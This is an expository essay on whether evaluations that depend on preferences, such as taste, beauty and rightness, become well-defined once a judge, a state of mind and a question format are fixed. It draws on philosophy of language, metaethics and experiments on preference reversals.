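# Can an evaluation that depends on human preferences be made definite by naming a person and a state of mind?

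## Evaluations that depend on who judges

An evaluation is a judgement that one thing is better, funnier, more beautiful or more worth having than another. Many evaluations seem to depend on the preferences of the person making them. This dependence is awkward for philosophers who want to know whether such judgements can be true, and for welfare economists, who compare whole states of society by how well they serve people's preferences. One proposed remedy is to specify a person and a state of mind. "Is this joke funny?" may have no single answer, but perhaps "Does Ana find this joke funny when she is rested and sober?" has one. Whether the more specific question has a single answer is a separate issue from whether anyone has a reason to heed that answer, though people easily confuse the two.

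Suppose Ana and Ben hear the same recording of a melody on Monday evening. Ana rates it 8 out of 10 and Ben rates it 3. On Tuesday morning Ana listens to the same recording again and rates it 5. Is the recording good?

Real listeners behave much like this. Bruder, Poeppel and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Perceptual (but not acoustic) features predict singing voice preferences*, asked 326 people to rate short excerpts of two melodies, sung by 16 trained singers, on a nine-point scale. Each person rated sixteen of the excerpts twice in a session of about twelve minutes. The correlation between a listener's first and second ratings averaged 0.41, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and 0 no relation. Agreement between different listeners was far lower, at 0.10 on a measure that runs from 0 for chance to 1 for complete agreement. Careless clicking explains some of the disagreement, but agreement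 rose only to 0.19 among the 145 most consistent listeners. Average ratings were much more stable than individual ones. When 42 listeners in a German laboratory rated the same excerpts, their average ratings correlated at 0.85 with those of the 326 American online listeners. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, also found that preferences were mostly individual when 62 people rated 22 singers in five styles, including lullaby, opera aria and reading aloud.

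In *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, the linguist Peter Lasersohn (2005) examined the possible meanings of "fun" and "tasty". He left "good" and "beautiful" aside, but most of his points also apply to the question of whether the melody is good.

Reading "good" as "good for me" doesn't explain why Ana and Ben seem to disagree about the melody, since two people don't disagree when one says "I'm a doctor" and the other says "I'm not a doctor". It might mean "good for our group", but Lasersohn doubts that a survey of the other passengers would convince someone who hated a roller coaster that the ride was fun. "Good for at least one person" is too weak, because almost everything would qualify. "Good for people in general" doesn't fit Lasersohn's example of a man happily cataloguing his paper clips, who can say "This is fun!" while knowing that nobody else would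 enjoy it. The melody might simply be good or bad, whoever is listening, but someone who has tasted a chili and liked it seems entitled to call it tasty, even if their tongue is unusual and flavours taste different to them. Finally, "This is fun!" might make no claim and only express a feeling, like "Whee!", but "That's not true!" is a sensible reply to "This is fun!" and a bizarre one to "Whee!".

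Lasersohn's answer is that Ana and Ben assert and deny the same thing, which is true relative to one of them and false relative to the other. Other linguists and philosophers prefer different answers. We don't need to settle that dispute to ask what happens when someone states the missing information.

### The hidden inputs

A function, in mathematics, is a rule that assigns exactly one output to each input. Write V for the evaluation and give it four inputs:

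V(person, state, question format, thing)

The state is the person's mood, knowledge, attention and recent experience when they judge. The question format covers whether the person gives a rating, a price or a choice, how the question is worded, and whether the options are shown together or separately. The thing is whatever the person is judging, or the pair on offer if the format is a choice. In ordinary talk people mention only the thing, so the other inputs count as hidden.

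Ana and Ben's ratings then look like this:

- V(Ana, Monday evening, rating out of ten, melody) = 8
- V(Ben, Monday evening, rating out of ten, melody) = 3
- V(Ana, Tuesday morning, rating out of ten, melody) = 5

The values 8, 3 and 5 do not conflict. They seem to conflict only if someone shortens all three evaluations to V(melody), because one input then appears to produce three different results.

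In *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement*, Max Kölbel (2020) makes evaluations depend on both a person and a state. On his schema, it is correct for a person to apply a concept such as beauty or funniness to an object if and only if that person is disposed, under favourable conditions, to respond to it in a certain way. The response is amusement for funniness and something like aesthetic appreciation for beauty. As evidence, he argues that someone who keeps calling jokes funny that never amuse them, even in good conditions, does not seem to have grasped the concept. Kölbel includes the person explicitly, but the state only as part of "favourable conditions", and he does not spell out what makes conditions favourable. He also points out that judge-dependent evaluations need not vary between people. If everyone happened to laugh at the same jokes, those jokes would be funny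 for everyone, even though funniness would still depend on the judge.

Asking which of two things is "better", rather than whether one is "good", removes the fuzzy threshold, but the answer can still depend on who judges. For height, removing the threshold is enough. Two people who know everyone's measurements can still argue about whether Bert is tall, since they may draw the line in different places, but not about whether Alice is taller than Bert. Alex Silk's *Evaluational Adjectives* shows that "tasty" behaves differently. Two people can know everything about the ingredients of two cakes, and about each other's experience of eating them, and still dispute which cake is tastier. On Silk's account, how tasty each cake is depends on a body of tastes, and the same holds for "beautiful" and for moral adjectives. So the answer to "Is this melody better than that one?" also depends on inputs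 that the question doesn't state.

### Supplying the inputs one at a time

*2-Place and 1-Place Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes the step on which the whole proposal depends, which is filling in one input of a function that needs more than one. The function plus needs two numbers: plus(2, 3) is 5. Supplying only the 2 gives plus(2), a new function that adds 2 to its input, so it turns 3 into 5 and 7 into 9. Filling in an input this way is called "partial application", though programmers also call it currying, after the mathematician Haskell Curry. Strictly, currying means rewriting a function so that it accepts its inputs one at a time. Yudkowsky uses "currying" for both.

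The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* illustrates the same step with a machine that loads its inputs into memory one at a time. Stopping it after the first input leaves what is in effect a different machine, which already has that input and needs one fewer. If the original machine computes the longest side of a right triangle from the two shorter ones, stopping it after a 3 leaves a machine for right triangles with one short side of length 3, which produces 5 when given 4.

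The evaluation works the same way. V(Ana) is a function of a state, a question format and a thing. Fixing the state as "Monday evening" and the format as "rating out of ten" leaves a function of the thing alone. This function assigns the melody an 8, and anyone, including Ben, can accept that it does.

Yudkowsky's illustration comes from old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. Fred, the artist, assumes the monster is attracted to her because she has soft skin instead of slimy scales. He mistakenly treats sexiness as a function of one input, the creature admired, when it also depends on the admirer. He never notices the second input because he always judges by his own responses.

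There are two ways to put this right. One is to keep both inputs in view and say that the woman is sexy to Fred and not to the monster, whose name is Bloogah. The other is to let each admirer have a separate one-input function. Yudkowsky gives these functions arbitrary serial numbers. Fred uses Sexiness_20934, on which the woman scores 5. Bloogah uses Sexiness_72546, on which she scores 0.01 and a slime mold scores 3. Fred and Bloogah can agree about all of these scores. Each function is a rule about such things as curves and skin texture, and a full statement of the rule for Sexiness_20934 need not mention Fred at all. That Fred happens to use it is a fact about Fred. (Should his taste change, he would be using a different function, and the old one would go on giving the old scores.)

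Currying connects the two descriptions. Supplying Fred to the two-input function gives Sexiness_20934, which returns 5 when given the woman. The example has only one hidden input. This assumes that Fred has one way of judging at a time, whatever his mood and however he is asked. For Ana, we seem to need something more like a full setting, meaning one complete choice of person or people, state and question format, plus a scale and weights if there are several people.

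### Preferences and numbers

A preference is a comparison made by a particular person, as when Ana prefers one melody to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes preferences from impersonal claims that one thing is better than another, and from verdicts on a single thing, such as "good". A ranking puts all the options in order, with ties allowed. To have a ranking, a person must be able to compare every pair of options, and if they rank A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, they must also rank A at least as high as C.

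A ranking gives no information about strength of preference, which is how much more someone prefers one thing to another. If Ana's ratings mean only an order, then 8, 6 and 3 are equivalent to 100, 2 and 1. To give the gaps between ratings a meaning, economists usually use gambles, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose Ana likes A best and C least, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Then B is 70% of the way from C to A on her scale. This method measures the gaps between Ana's options relative to one another, but it doesn't compare them with Ben's.

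### What "well-defined" means

Naming the person who judges does not guarantee that an evaluative question is well-defined, meaning that it has exactly one answer for each case it covers. "Is the melody good?" has several answers until someone says for whom, but a question about a named person's preferences may still have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. "They are equally bad" would be an answer, but being unable to compare them is not. Reflection sometimes reveals a preference the person already had, but she might also be able to settle on a preference in several different ways, or not at all.

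The definition does not require that anybody can find the answer. If a concertgoer in 1850 preferred the first song to the second and died without telling anyone, the question of which song she preferred still has one answer, even though it is lost. Some philosophers think that much of ordinary language works like this. Timothy Williamson, whose view Lasersohn discusses, holds that even "thin" has an exact boundary that nobody can discover. Lasersohn does not think this helps explain disagreements about taste. A person who has just ridden a roller coaster is about as well placed as anyone could be to say whether it was fun, so ignorance is a poor explanation of why two riders disagree.

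Whether people agree about a claim is separate from whether its truth depends on who is judging. In another of Lasersohn's examples, two diners argue over whether a chili contains pork, and one of them is wrong. Everyone in a car, meanwhile, may agree that a building is on the left side of the road because they all happen to be facing the same way. As Yudkowsky notes, it is senseless to ask which side the building is on apart from anyone's direction of travel.

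A well-defined answer can also be the wrong answer to the question people cared about. For example, a rule could score each melody by the number of letters in its title. Every titled melody would get exactly one score, and anyone could check it, but nobody would take it as a measure of how good the melody is.

Last, an answer can have authority, meaning that it gives someone a reason to act or choose by it. Bloogah the monster can work out that the woman scores 5 on Sexiness_20934 and get the same result as Fred. Yudkowsky observes that Bloogah would not dispute that number if, for some odd reason, it cared about the function. But Bloogah doesn't care about it, and uses a different function to decide whom to carry off.

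### Three ways to fill in the blanks

The simplest proposal is to name a reference person, whose preferences settle the evaluation. "Good" then means "good by Ana's preferences", and Ben's 3 no longer counts. But Ana gave two ratings, so whoever names her still has to say which one counts, and whether the evaluation should change if her tastes change over the years.

A fuller proposal also names Ana's state of mind and the question format. Ana rates the melody 8 on Monday evening and 5 on Tuesday morning, so picking one of those occasions settles the rating for this melody. But judging a melody she did not hear on Monday requires a description of the state she was in, and "Monday evening" says too little about it. It is unclear how much the description would have to include before only one rating was possible. Somebody also has to choose the state. It could be an ordinary one, or an improved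 one in which Ana is calm and fully informed, and she may give different ratings in each.

The remaining proposal brings Ben back in. Take each person's evaluation, multiply it by a weight, and add up the results:

Total(x) = w₁V₁(x) + w₂V₂(x) + … + wₙVₙ(x)

Here V₁ is the first person's function with the state and question format already supplied, w₁ is that person's weight, and so on for the rest of the group. Suppose Ana rates the original melody 8 and a second melody 6, while Ben rates them 3 and 4. With equal weights, the original wins by 11 to 10. If Ben's ratings count three times, the original loses by 17 to 18. Each total is definite once the weights are chosen, but the ratings do not determine the weights. They also do not show whether one point from Ana expresses as strong a preference as one point from Ben.

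## Naming one person as the reference

Suppose a group agrees to settle questions of attractiveness by consulting Fred, the magazine artist. "By Fred's preferences" can still mean three things. On the flexible reading, it means whatever Fred prefers at the time and in the circumstances under discussion. On the fixed reading, it means what Fred actually prefers now, even if he changes later. It can also mean the ranking itself, written out as a rule about curves, skin and clothing, with no mention of Fred. To distinguish these meanings, assume for now that Fred has exactly one ranking at any time.

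### The pill test

All three give the same answers as long as Fred's taste stays the same. Suppose that tomorrow he takes a pill that gives him exactly the taste of Bloogah, the monster. He then switches from Sexiness_20934, which ranks the woman on the cover above a slime mould, to Sexiness_72546, which ranks the mould above her. Is the woman or the mould more attractive?

On the flexible reading, the woman is more attractive today and the mould will be more attractive tomorrow, even though neither will have changed. Drugging Fred can therefore make the mould more attractive. This matters more if people use Fred to settle what is good, because they could then make the world better by changing only Fred.

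On the fixed reading, the woman will still be more attractive than the mould tomorrow, even though Fred will then prefer the mould, because the group tied attractiveness to the preferences he has today. Giving a date in the definition avoids the confusion caused by "now", which refers to a different moment each time somebody says it. If Fred repeats the group's definition with "now" after taking the pill, he ties attractiveness to his new taste.

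The written-out ranking and the fixed reading both put the woman ahead if Fred takes the pill tomorrow, but they can differ if he has already taken it. Suppose he took it last night and nobody noticed. If the group agrees this morning to go by what Fred actually prefers now, they rank the mould above the woman. If they instead adopt a rule that someone copied down from Fred last week, the woman is still ahead, although the rule no longer describes Fred.

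| Which is more attractive? | Fred takes the pill tomorrow | Fred took the pill last night |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible reading | The woman today, the mould tomorrow | The mould |
| Fixed reading, as of this morning | The woman | The mould |
| Ranking written out last week | The woman | The woman |

### Water on Twin Earth

Philosophers call a term rigid if it refers to the same thing in every possible situation that people use it to discuss. "Fred's favourite" isn't rigid, since Fred might have had a different favourite.

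The usual illustration is Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and lakes is another substance, XYZ, instead of H2O. The story is set a few centuries ago, when nobody on either planet knows how to test for the difference, and the question is whether Twin Earth has water. *2-Place and 1-Place Words* treats this as a question about functions. "Water" could be a function that takes in a world and returns whatever the clear liquid there is, which is H2O for Earth and XYZ for Twin Earth. Or "water" could be the result of applying that function to Earth, in which case it refers to H2O everywhere and Twin Earth has none. Yudkowsky blames the confusion in the philosophical debate on people instinctively switching between these two uses.

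The rigid use separates how people identify a thing from what the word refers to. People on Earth identified water by its look and taste, but the word refers to the liquid itself, so a different liquid with the same look and taste would not be water. Similarly, on the fixed reading, Fred's present preferences pick out a ranking, and that ranking stays the same even if his preferences later change.

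### Who counts as "we"

A definition of value can refer to a group instead of to Fred. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), David Lewis proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021) explains what Lewis meant by valuing and by ideal conditions. To value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away desires the cigarette without valuing it. The ideal conditions involve becoming well acquainted with the thing in imagination. People often judge things they haven't properly imagined, so they can be wrong about what is valuable, and Lewis denied that our beliefs about value are automatically true.

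"We" is harder to define. As Nolan reads the theory, who "we" includes depends on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and in the extreme case it includes only the person talking about what is valuable. If "we" includes everybody and people's dispositions differ enough, nothing may qualify as a value. If it includes only the speaker, there is value-for-Ana and value-for-Ben, but no plain value for them to argue about.

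Lewis also had to decide whether his definition was flexible or fixed. Suppose human beings had been disposed, under ideal conditions, to value cruelty. Cruelty would then have been a value if "we" means people as they would have been. It would not have been one if "we" means people as they actually are, just as the woman stays ahead of the mould after Fred's pill. Lewis said that his theory does not quite imply that different dispositions would have meant different values, but that it "comes too close for comfort". In a footnote that Nolan quotes, he called his own position "subjectivism with bells and whistles". Fixing "we" to actual people does little to remove the discomfort, because the cruel population could have adopted the same definition, with "we" fixed to themselves, and would then have spoken truly when they called cruelty a value.

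### "Right" as a fixed computation

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Meaning of Right*, leaves the person out of the definition. When he calls an act right, he means that it does well on a very long list of questions, such as whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and whether they control their own lives. None of the questions is about what he wants. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, he might kill them, but it would not be right, because the questions would still have the same answers. The list doesn't depend on a vote either. If three people find a pie and one of them insists on having all of it, he thinks a fair division is still a third each, because fairness is not whatever everyone present thinks is fair.

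Yudkowsky argues that a property can belong to the things people are judging even if people detect it only by an odd calculation in their heads. He imagines a mind that automatically sees any group of objects in terms of the remainder after division by five. To this mind, 17 objects and 2 objects both look "2-ish". Its owner might mistake 2-ishness for a physical property like electric charge, but it is still true that the 17 objects are 2-ish and false that they are 3-ish. Yudkowsky thinks rightness works the same way, with a vastly more complicated calculation.

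The list includes the moral arguments that would change his mind if he heard them, so his present values only approximate it. When two people argue about right and wrong, they are comparing approximations. He hopes for a good deal of overlap among human beings, but not among all possible minds.

Critics have charged that this is relativism in new words. They grant that the questions on the list never mention a speaker, but they argue that what the speaker cares about determines which list the word "right" stands for. A contented murderer would use the word for a different list, and when he said "murder is right", his statement would be true in his slightly different language.

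Defenders reply that the critics confuse a cause with a justification. People should pull a child off the railway tracks because the child should live. Human brains care about children, which explains why anyone makes the calculation, but this caring is not an input to it. A relativist, as the defenders use the word, has to say that killing would be right if everybody wanted it, and anyone who uses the fixed list will deny this.

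The defenders' reply works against the flexible reading, but it doesn't answer the critics' point about the murderer's language. Once both sides accept that wanting to kill wouldn't make killing right, and that a creature with other values would use another list, they are partly arguing about who should be called a relativist. The rest of the dispute is about whether anything favours one list over another for someone who has adopted neither.

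The other objection is that the account makes people infallible about their basic values. Someone who defines a metre as the length of a particular bar knows, without measuring, that the bar is a metre long. Similarly, if "right" stands for whatever a speaker's deepest values favour, the speaker knows without reflection that those values are right. This seems too easy, since people sometimes wonder whether everything they care about is misguided.

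Yudkowsky denies that anyone is infallible. The full calculation is too large to write down, and the people who use it don't know what it contains. They can also use one part of their values to question another. Someone who feels that interracial marriage is repugnant can weigh that feeling against the argument that it hurts nobody if both partners consent, and conclude that the feeling was wrong. Any particular moral conviction might turn out to be wrong in this way.

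The critics answer that this allows for mistakes about what is on the list, but not for the list itself being mistaken. If two people have worked out everything their values imply and still differ about abortion, then on Yudkowsky's account they have nothing left to disagree about. The critics think one of them could still be wrong. They appeal to G. E. Moore's "open question" argument. For any natural property, it seems to make sense to agree that an act has the property and still ask whether the act is good. Yudkowsky replies that the question feels open because nobody can read their own calculation, and that writing out both sides in full would give "A = A". This explains how the question could feel open even if he were right about the meaning of "right", but it is no evidence that he is right. The objection is also more serious for some evaluations than for others. Few people would mind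 learning that Fred can't be fundamentally mistaken about what attracts him, but it is much stranger to think that nobody can be fundamentally mistaken about right and wrong.

### Losing the disagreement

Fred calls the woman attractive and Bloogah says that she isn't. If each uses his own function, Fred's claim is about Sexiness_20934 and Bloogah's is about Sexiness_72546, so both claims are true and they don't contradict each other. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, calls this the problem of lost disagreement. In *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, Dreier (2009) treats it as data that two people disagree when one says that withdrawing from Iraq is wrong and the other says that it isn't, so a theory on which they don't disagree is wrong about something.

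Making everybody use Fred's ranking lets people contradict each other again. If Ana says that Fred prefers the woman and Bloogah says that he prefers the mould, one of them is mistaken. But they are now arguing about Fred, and Bloogah's original complaint about the woman had nothing to do with Fred.

It might help to say that people in a conversation share a standard, so that "funny" means funny by the sense of humour they have in common. MacFarlane objects that people can disagree without being in the same conversation. When he was ten, he used to say that fish sticks were delicious. He now says they aren't, and he seems to disagree with his younger self, though the two aren't in conversation.

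Charles Stevenson replied that the conflict lies in people's attitudes. In an example Dreier takes from him, one friend wants to go to the cinema and the other wants to go to a concert. Neither has said anything false, but they disagree about what to do. This account fits people who have to choose together, like Ana and Ben deciding on one recording for a party. It fits Fred and Bloogah less well. If Fred would like to take the woman to dinner and Bloogah would rather carry off a slime mould, their attitudes differ, but they can both have what they want.

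Dreier finds a further difficulty in Allan Gibbard's version of this idea, in which a person who says what someone ought to do is expressing a plan. A "not" can go in three places in the sentence "Judith thinks you ought to write the invitation by hand." Judith may have no view, she may think you ought not to write it by hand, or she may think it is not the case that you ought to, because printing it would be fine too. Having no plan matches the first case, and planning not to write by hand matches the second, but there is no plan that matches the opinion that either way is fine. Gibbard could say that someone with this opinion disagrees with everyone who thinks handwriting is required. But he was supposed to explain disagreement by conflicting plans, and Judith has no plan that conflicts with theirs.

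Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that two people can use a word to disagree even if they mean different things by it. They discuss R. M. Hare's story, while distancing themselves from its stereotypes, of a missionary among cannibals who call people "good" for being bold and collecting scalps. The missionary applies the word to the meek and gentle. Hare reasoned that the two sides disagree, so they must mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell think that the two sides could mean different things and still disagree about how to use the word. In what they call a metalinguistic negotiation, each side promotes its own usage by using the word that way, without mentioning that the argument is about language. Two people who know everything about chess might do the same when they argue over whether it is a sport, particularly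 if a grant for sports clubs depends on the answer.

Plunkett and Sundell see a resemblance between their account and Stevenson's description of how people press each other to change the criteria for emotionally loaded words, but they don't adopt his view that such words have a special emotive meaning. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that negotiating over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some value disputes are about words, but thinks Plunkett and Sundell have the justification backwards when they base the best use of a word on the social role it already has.

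The role of the word seems to matter, at least for whether the argument is worth having. Fred and Bloogah do nothing together that depends on the word "attractive", so either could switch to a new word without losing anything. A community that uses "good" to decide whom to praise and what to teach its children has more at stake. But its members would be arguing about which ranking the word should refer to, and they can't settle that by appealing to one of the rankings in dispute.

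MacFarlane, like Lasersohn, holds that Fred accepts and Bloogah rejects the same claim, which is true relative to Fred's taste and false relative to Bloogah's. But he points out that accepting and rejecting the same claim is not enough for disagreement. If the truth of the claim "Joe is sitting" can change with time, one person can accept it at 2 p.m. and another reject it at 3 p.m., and both may be right, because Joe may have stood up. So MacFarlane also requires that the acceptance and the rejection cannot both be accurate.

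The question is then whose taste determines accuracy. If it is each speaker's own, Fred and Bloogah are both accurate, and they disagree no more than the two people watching Joe. MacFarlane uses the assessor's taste for both speakers. When Fred assesses the exchange, Fred is accurate and Bloogah isn't, and when Bloogah assesses it, the reverse is true. No assessor can count both as accurate. In later comments on Baghramian and Coliva's book *Relativism*, he adds that the two sides can even agree that one speaker's accuracy rules out the other's, while disagreeing about which speaker is accurate. This gives the pill test another result. After taking the pill, Fred could correctly say that he had been wrong to call the woman attractive, just as MacFarlane now thinks he was wrong about fish sticks.

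Dreier replies that a formal condition is too easy to meet. Suppose people invent the sentence "It is throbby in here", which a person may assert when they have a headache. One person asserts it, and another, whose head feels fine, assesses the claim from their own perspective and rejects it. They satisfy the condition but have nothing to disagree about, since one has a headache, the other doesn't, and both know it. MacFarlane therefore needs to explain why taste is different. Dreier reports his explanation as being that challenging each other makes people uncomfortable about their differences, which encourages them to align their attitudes. Dreier thinks this reverses the order, because people only feel challenged by someone's attitude if they already see it as disagreeing with their own. Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, also asks what distinctive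 practical difference it makes to treat truth as relative to an assessor.

MacFarlane's explanation is more convincing for friends who want to laugh at the same films than for Fred and Bloogah, who have no reason to make their tastes match. Still, each function gives the woman a definite score, whether or not Fred and Bloogah contradict each other.

### Finding out what the ranking contains

The ranking wouldn't mention Fred if it were written out, but nobody has done that. "Sexiness_20934" is only a serial number, so anyone who wants to know how a mermaid would score has to study Fred. Fred can't recite the rule, because he uses it without knowing what it is.

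An investigator who studies Fred gets scores for the particular things he has judged and has to infer his rule from them. Suppose Fred gives high scores to the women on ten magazine covers. He might like soft skin, or he might like anyone who resembles the heroines of the magazines he read as a boy. Both rules fit all ten covers, but they may score a mermaid differently because she has scales from the waist down. The investigator needs Fred's reaction to the mermaid to choose between the rules.

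Similarly, people before chemistry could talk about water without knowing that it was H2O, and chemists had to examine samples to find out. Fred is the sample for Sexiness_20934, but he is a good one only until he takes the pill. Testing his reactions after that would be like analysing a lake on Twin Earth to learn what water is made of. His old ranking would still include a score for the mermaid, but an investigator would have to recover it from records or from whatever Fred remembered.

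Naming Fred and giving a date therefore specifies whose ranking to use and when, but not what the ranking is. People have to infer it from what Fred says on particular occasions, and his answers may vary with his mood and the wording of the question.

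## How far mood, wording and order change a person's judgement

An investigator could rank two magazine covers by Fred's preference by asking him to choose one, or by asking what he would pay for each. In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose one thing and then set a higher price on the other. Economists had long assumed that both methods would give the same ranking.

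### Choosing and pricing

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* gives a typical pair of bets from an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents each. The safe bet had 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance in 12 of losing 24. The long shot had 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Each bet wins 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose the two about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% asked more for the long shot.

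A person who prefers one bet but puts a higher price on another can lose money without playing either, if they stick to both answers. Suppose Ana prefers the safe bet, but values the long shot at 12 chips and the safe bet at 8. Ben sells her the long shot for 12 chips, lets her swap it for the safe bet, and then buys the safe bet from her for 8. She has lost 4 chips and gained nothing, and Ben can repeat the trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some of their participants stuck to their answers and so could be exploited in this way.

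In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that none of this mattered for economics. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that subjects might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, tested whether subjects were bargaining, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained. The reversals also persisted in a later study with larger payoffs and in another where the money lay on a desk in front of the participant, though at a somewhat lower rate.

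Preference reversals disappeared in two sets of market experiments, by Chu and Chu in 1990 and by Cox and Grether in 1994, where people repeated their decisions, got feedback and lost a lot of money when they were inconsistent. The results could mean that practice helped people find out what they had wanted all along, or that the losses taught them to be consistent, whatever they wanted.

In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman looked for the cause of these reversals by also having people compare the bets with a fixed sum of cash. If Ana prices the long shot at 12 chips but would rather have 10 chips than the bet, her price is too high by the standard of her own choices. As usual, 40% to 50% of responses were reversals. A tenth of these came from circular preferences, and nearly two-thirds from overpricing the long shot. They argue that people overprice it because a question about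 money draws attention to the amount of money in the bet. If so, prizes such as restaurant dinners and cinema passes should produce fewer reversals than cash, and they did, at 24% against 41%.

The same thing happens without gambling. In the 1990 experiment, 74% of participants chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but 75% put a higher cash value on the $2,500. In another study, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer and then put a higher price on the computer. The widest gap Slovic reports came from a question about road safety, in which 67% of people chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make them equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

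### The three umpires

Slovic begins his article with a joke that Tversky and Richard Thaler retold in 1990. Three baseball umpires explain how they call pitches. The first says he calls them as he sees them, and the second says he calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

Applied to preferences, the first umpire's view of pitches implies that Fred has a ranking, just as he has a body temperature, and that his answers measure it with some error. The second umpire's view implies that he knows his ranking directly, as he knows the multiplication table. The third's implies that he often forms a preference while answering the question.

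Preference reversals count against the view that people know their preferences as directly as they know seven times eight. Someone with that knowledge wouldn't give a different answer when asked to price the options in dollars instead of choosing between them. It is harder to decide whether people have existing preferences that they report imperfectly, or construct their preferences when asked. Slovic favours the latter view, at least for complex or unfamiliar options such as jobs, surgery and changes to the environment. But someone who thinks the preferences already exist can say that prices measure them poorly and choices measure them better. The 1990 experiment can't refute this, because it used people's choices to measure whether their prices were too high. Slovic points out that calling a bet "overpriced" in this sense does not make the choice the true preference.

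Even if people construct their preferences when asked, V could still have exactly one output for each set of inputs. Fred might construct the same answer every time he was in the same state and heard the same question. But the inputs would then have to include the question format, because Fred would have no ranking of the covers independent of how he was asked.

### Seen together or apart

People can also reverse their preferences when every question asks for a price. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and wanted a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered an average of $27 for the larger one and $19 for the smaller one. Students who saw only one offered an average of $20 if it was the larger or $24 if it was the smaller.

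The $4 gap between the students who each saw only one dictionary was weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The difference between the two formats was much clearer. Hsee's explanation is that everyone knows a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see the two dictionaries together.

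If this explanation is right, the reversal should disappear when people know what the numbers mean. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, describe a test with 202 students and two CD players. One player held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. Lower distortion means better sound, but few people know whether 0.01% is good. Students who saw both players offered more for the better-sounding one ($228 against $204), but among students who saw only one, offers were higher for the player that held more discs ($256 against $212). When other students also learned that most players have ratings between 0.002% and 0.012%, offers were higher for the better-sounding player whether students saw one player or both.

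In another of their experiments, 294 students rated a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on a score in an invented exam. Students who knew nothing about the exam gave an applicant with 1,100 points an average of 5.1 and one with 1,400 points an average of 5.8. When students knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3. So a judgement can depend greatly on what the judge knows, which "Ana's preferences" doesn't specify.

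Hsee (1998) found that people who saw one set of dinnerware at a time preferred a set of 24 intact pieces to a set of 31 intact pieces that included the same 24, because the larger set also had a few broken pieces. People who saw both sets together preferred the larger one. In another study in the series, 83 people imagined getting a goodbye present from a friend. Those who imagined a $45 scarf, from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, thought the friend more generous than those who imagined a $55 coat, from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500.

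Psychologists often report the size of such a gap as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues repeated three of Hsee's 1998 studies in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023). *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, gives the results for the 403 participants. People who saw only one option again valued the lesser one more in all three studies. The values of d were 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in Hsee's studies. The team found weaker support for the unsurprising half of the reversal, that people prefer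 more when they see both options.

Neither of the two formats is clearly better. Seeing both dictionaries stops people from ignoring the number of entries. But Hsee and Zhang argued in 2004 that people who compare options side by side exaggerate how much a difference in quantity will matter to them later, when they have only one of the options. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a database of replications, records one attempt to repeat their work, with mixed results. As in the original, people comparing sales of 80 and 160 copies of a book overpredicted the difference in happiness.

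### Wording and stray numbers

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one version, the first programme saves 200 people, and the second has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other version, 400 people die under the first programme, and the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 people do. Both versions describe the same programmes. Among the 152 people who read about saving lives, 72% chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% of the 155 who read about deaths.

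Each person in this experiment read only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, 72% of people would choose the certain outcome in the first version and only 22% in the second. At least half would therefore change their answer with the wording.

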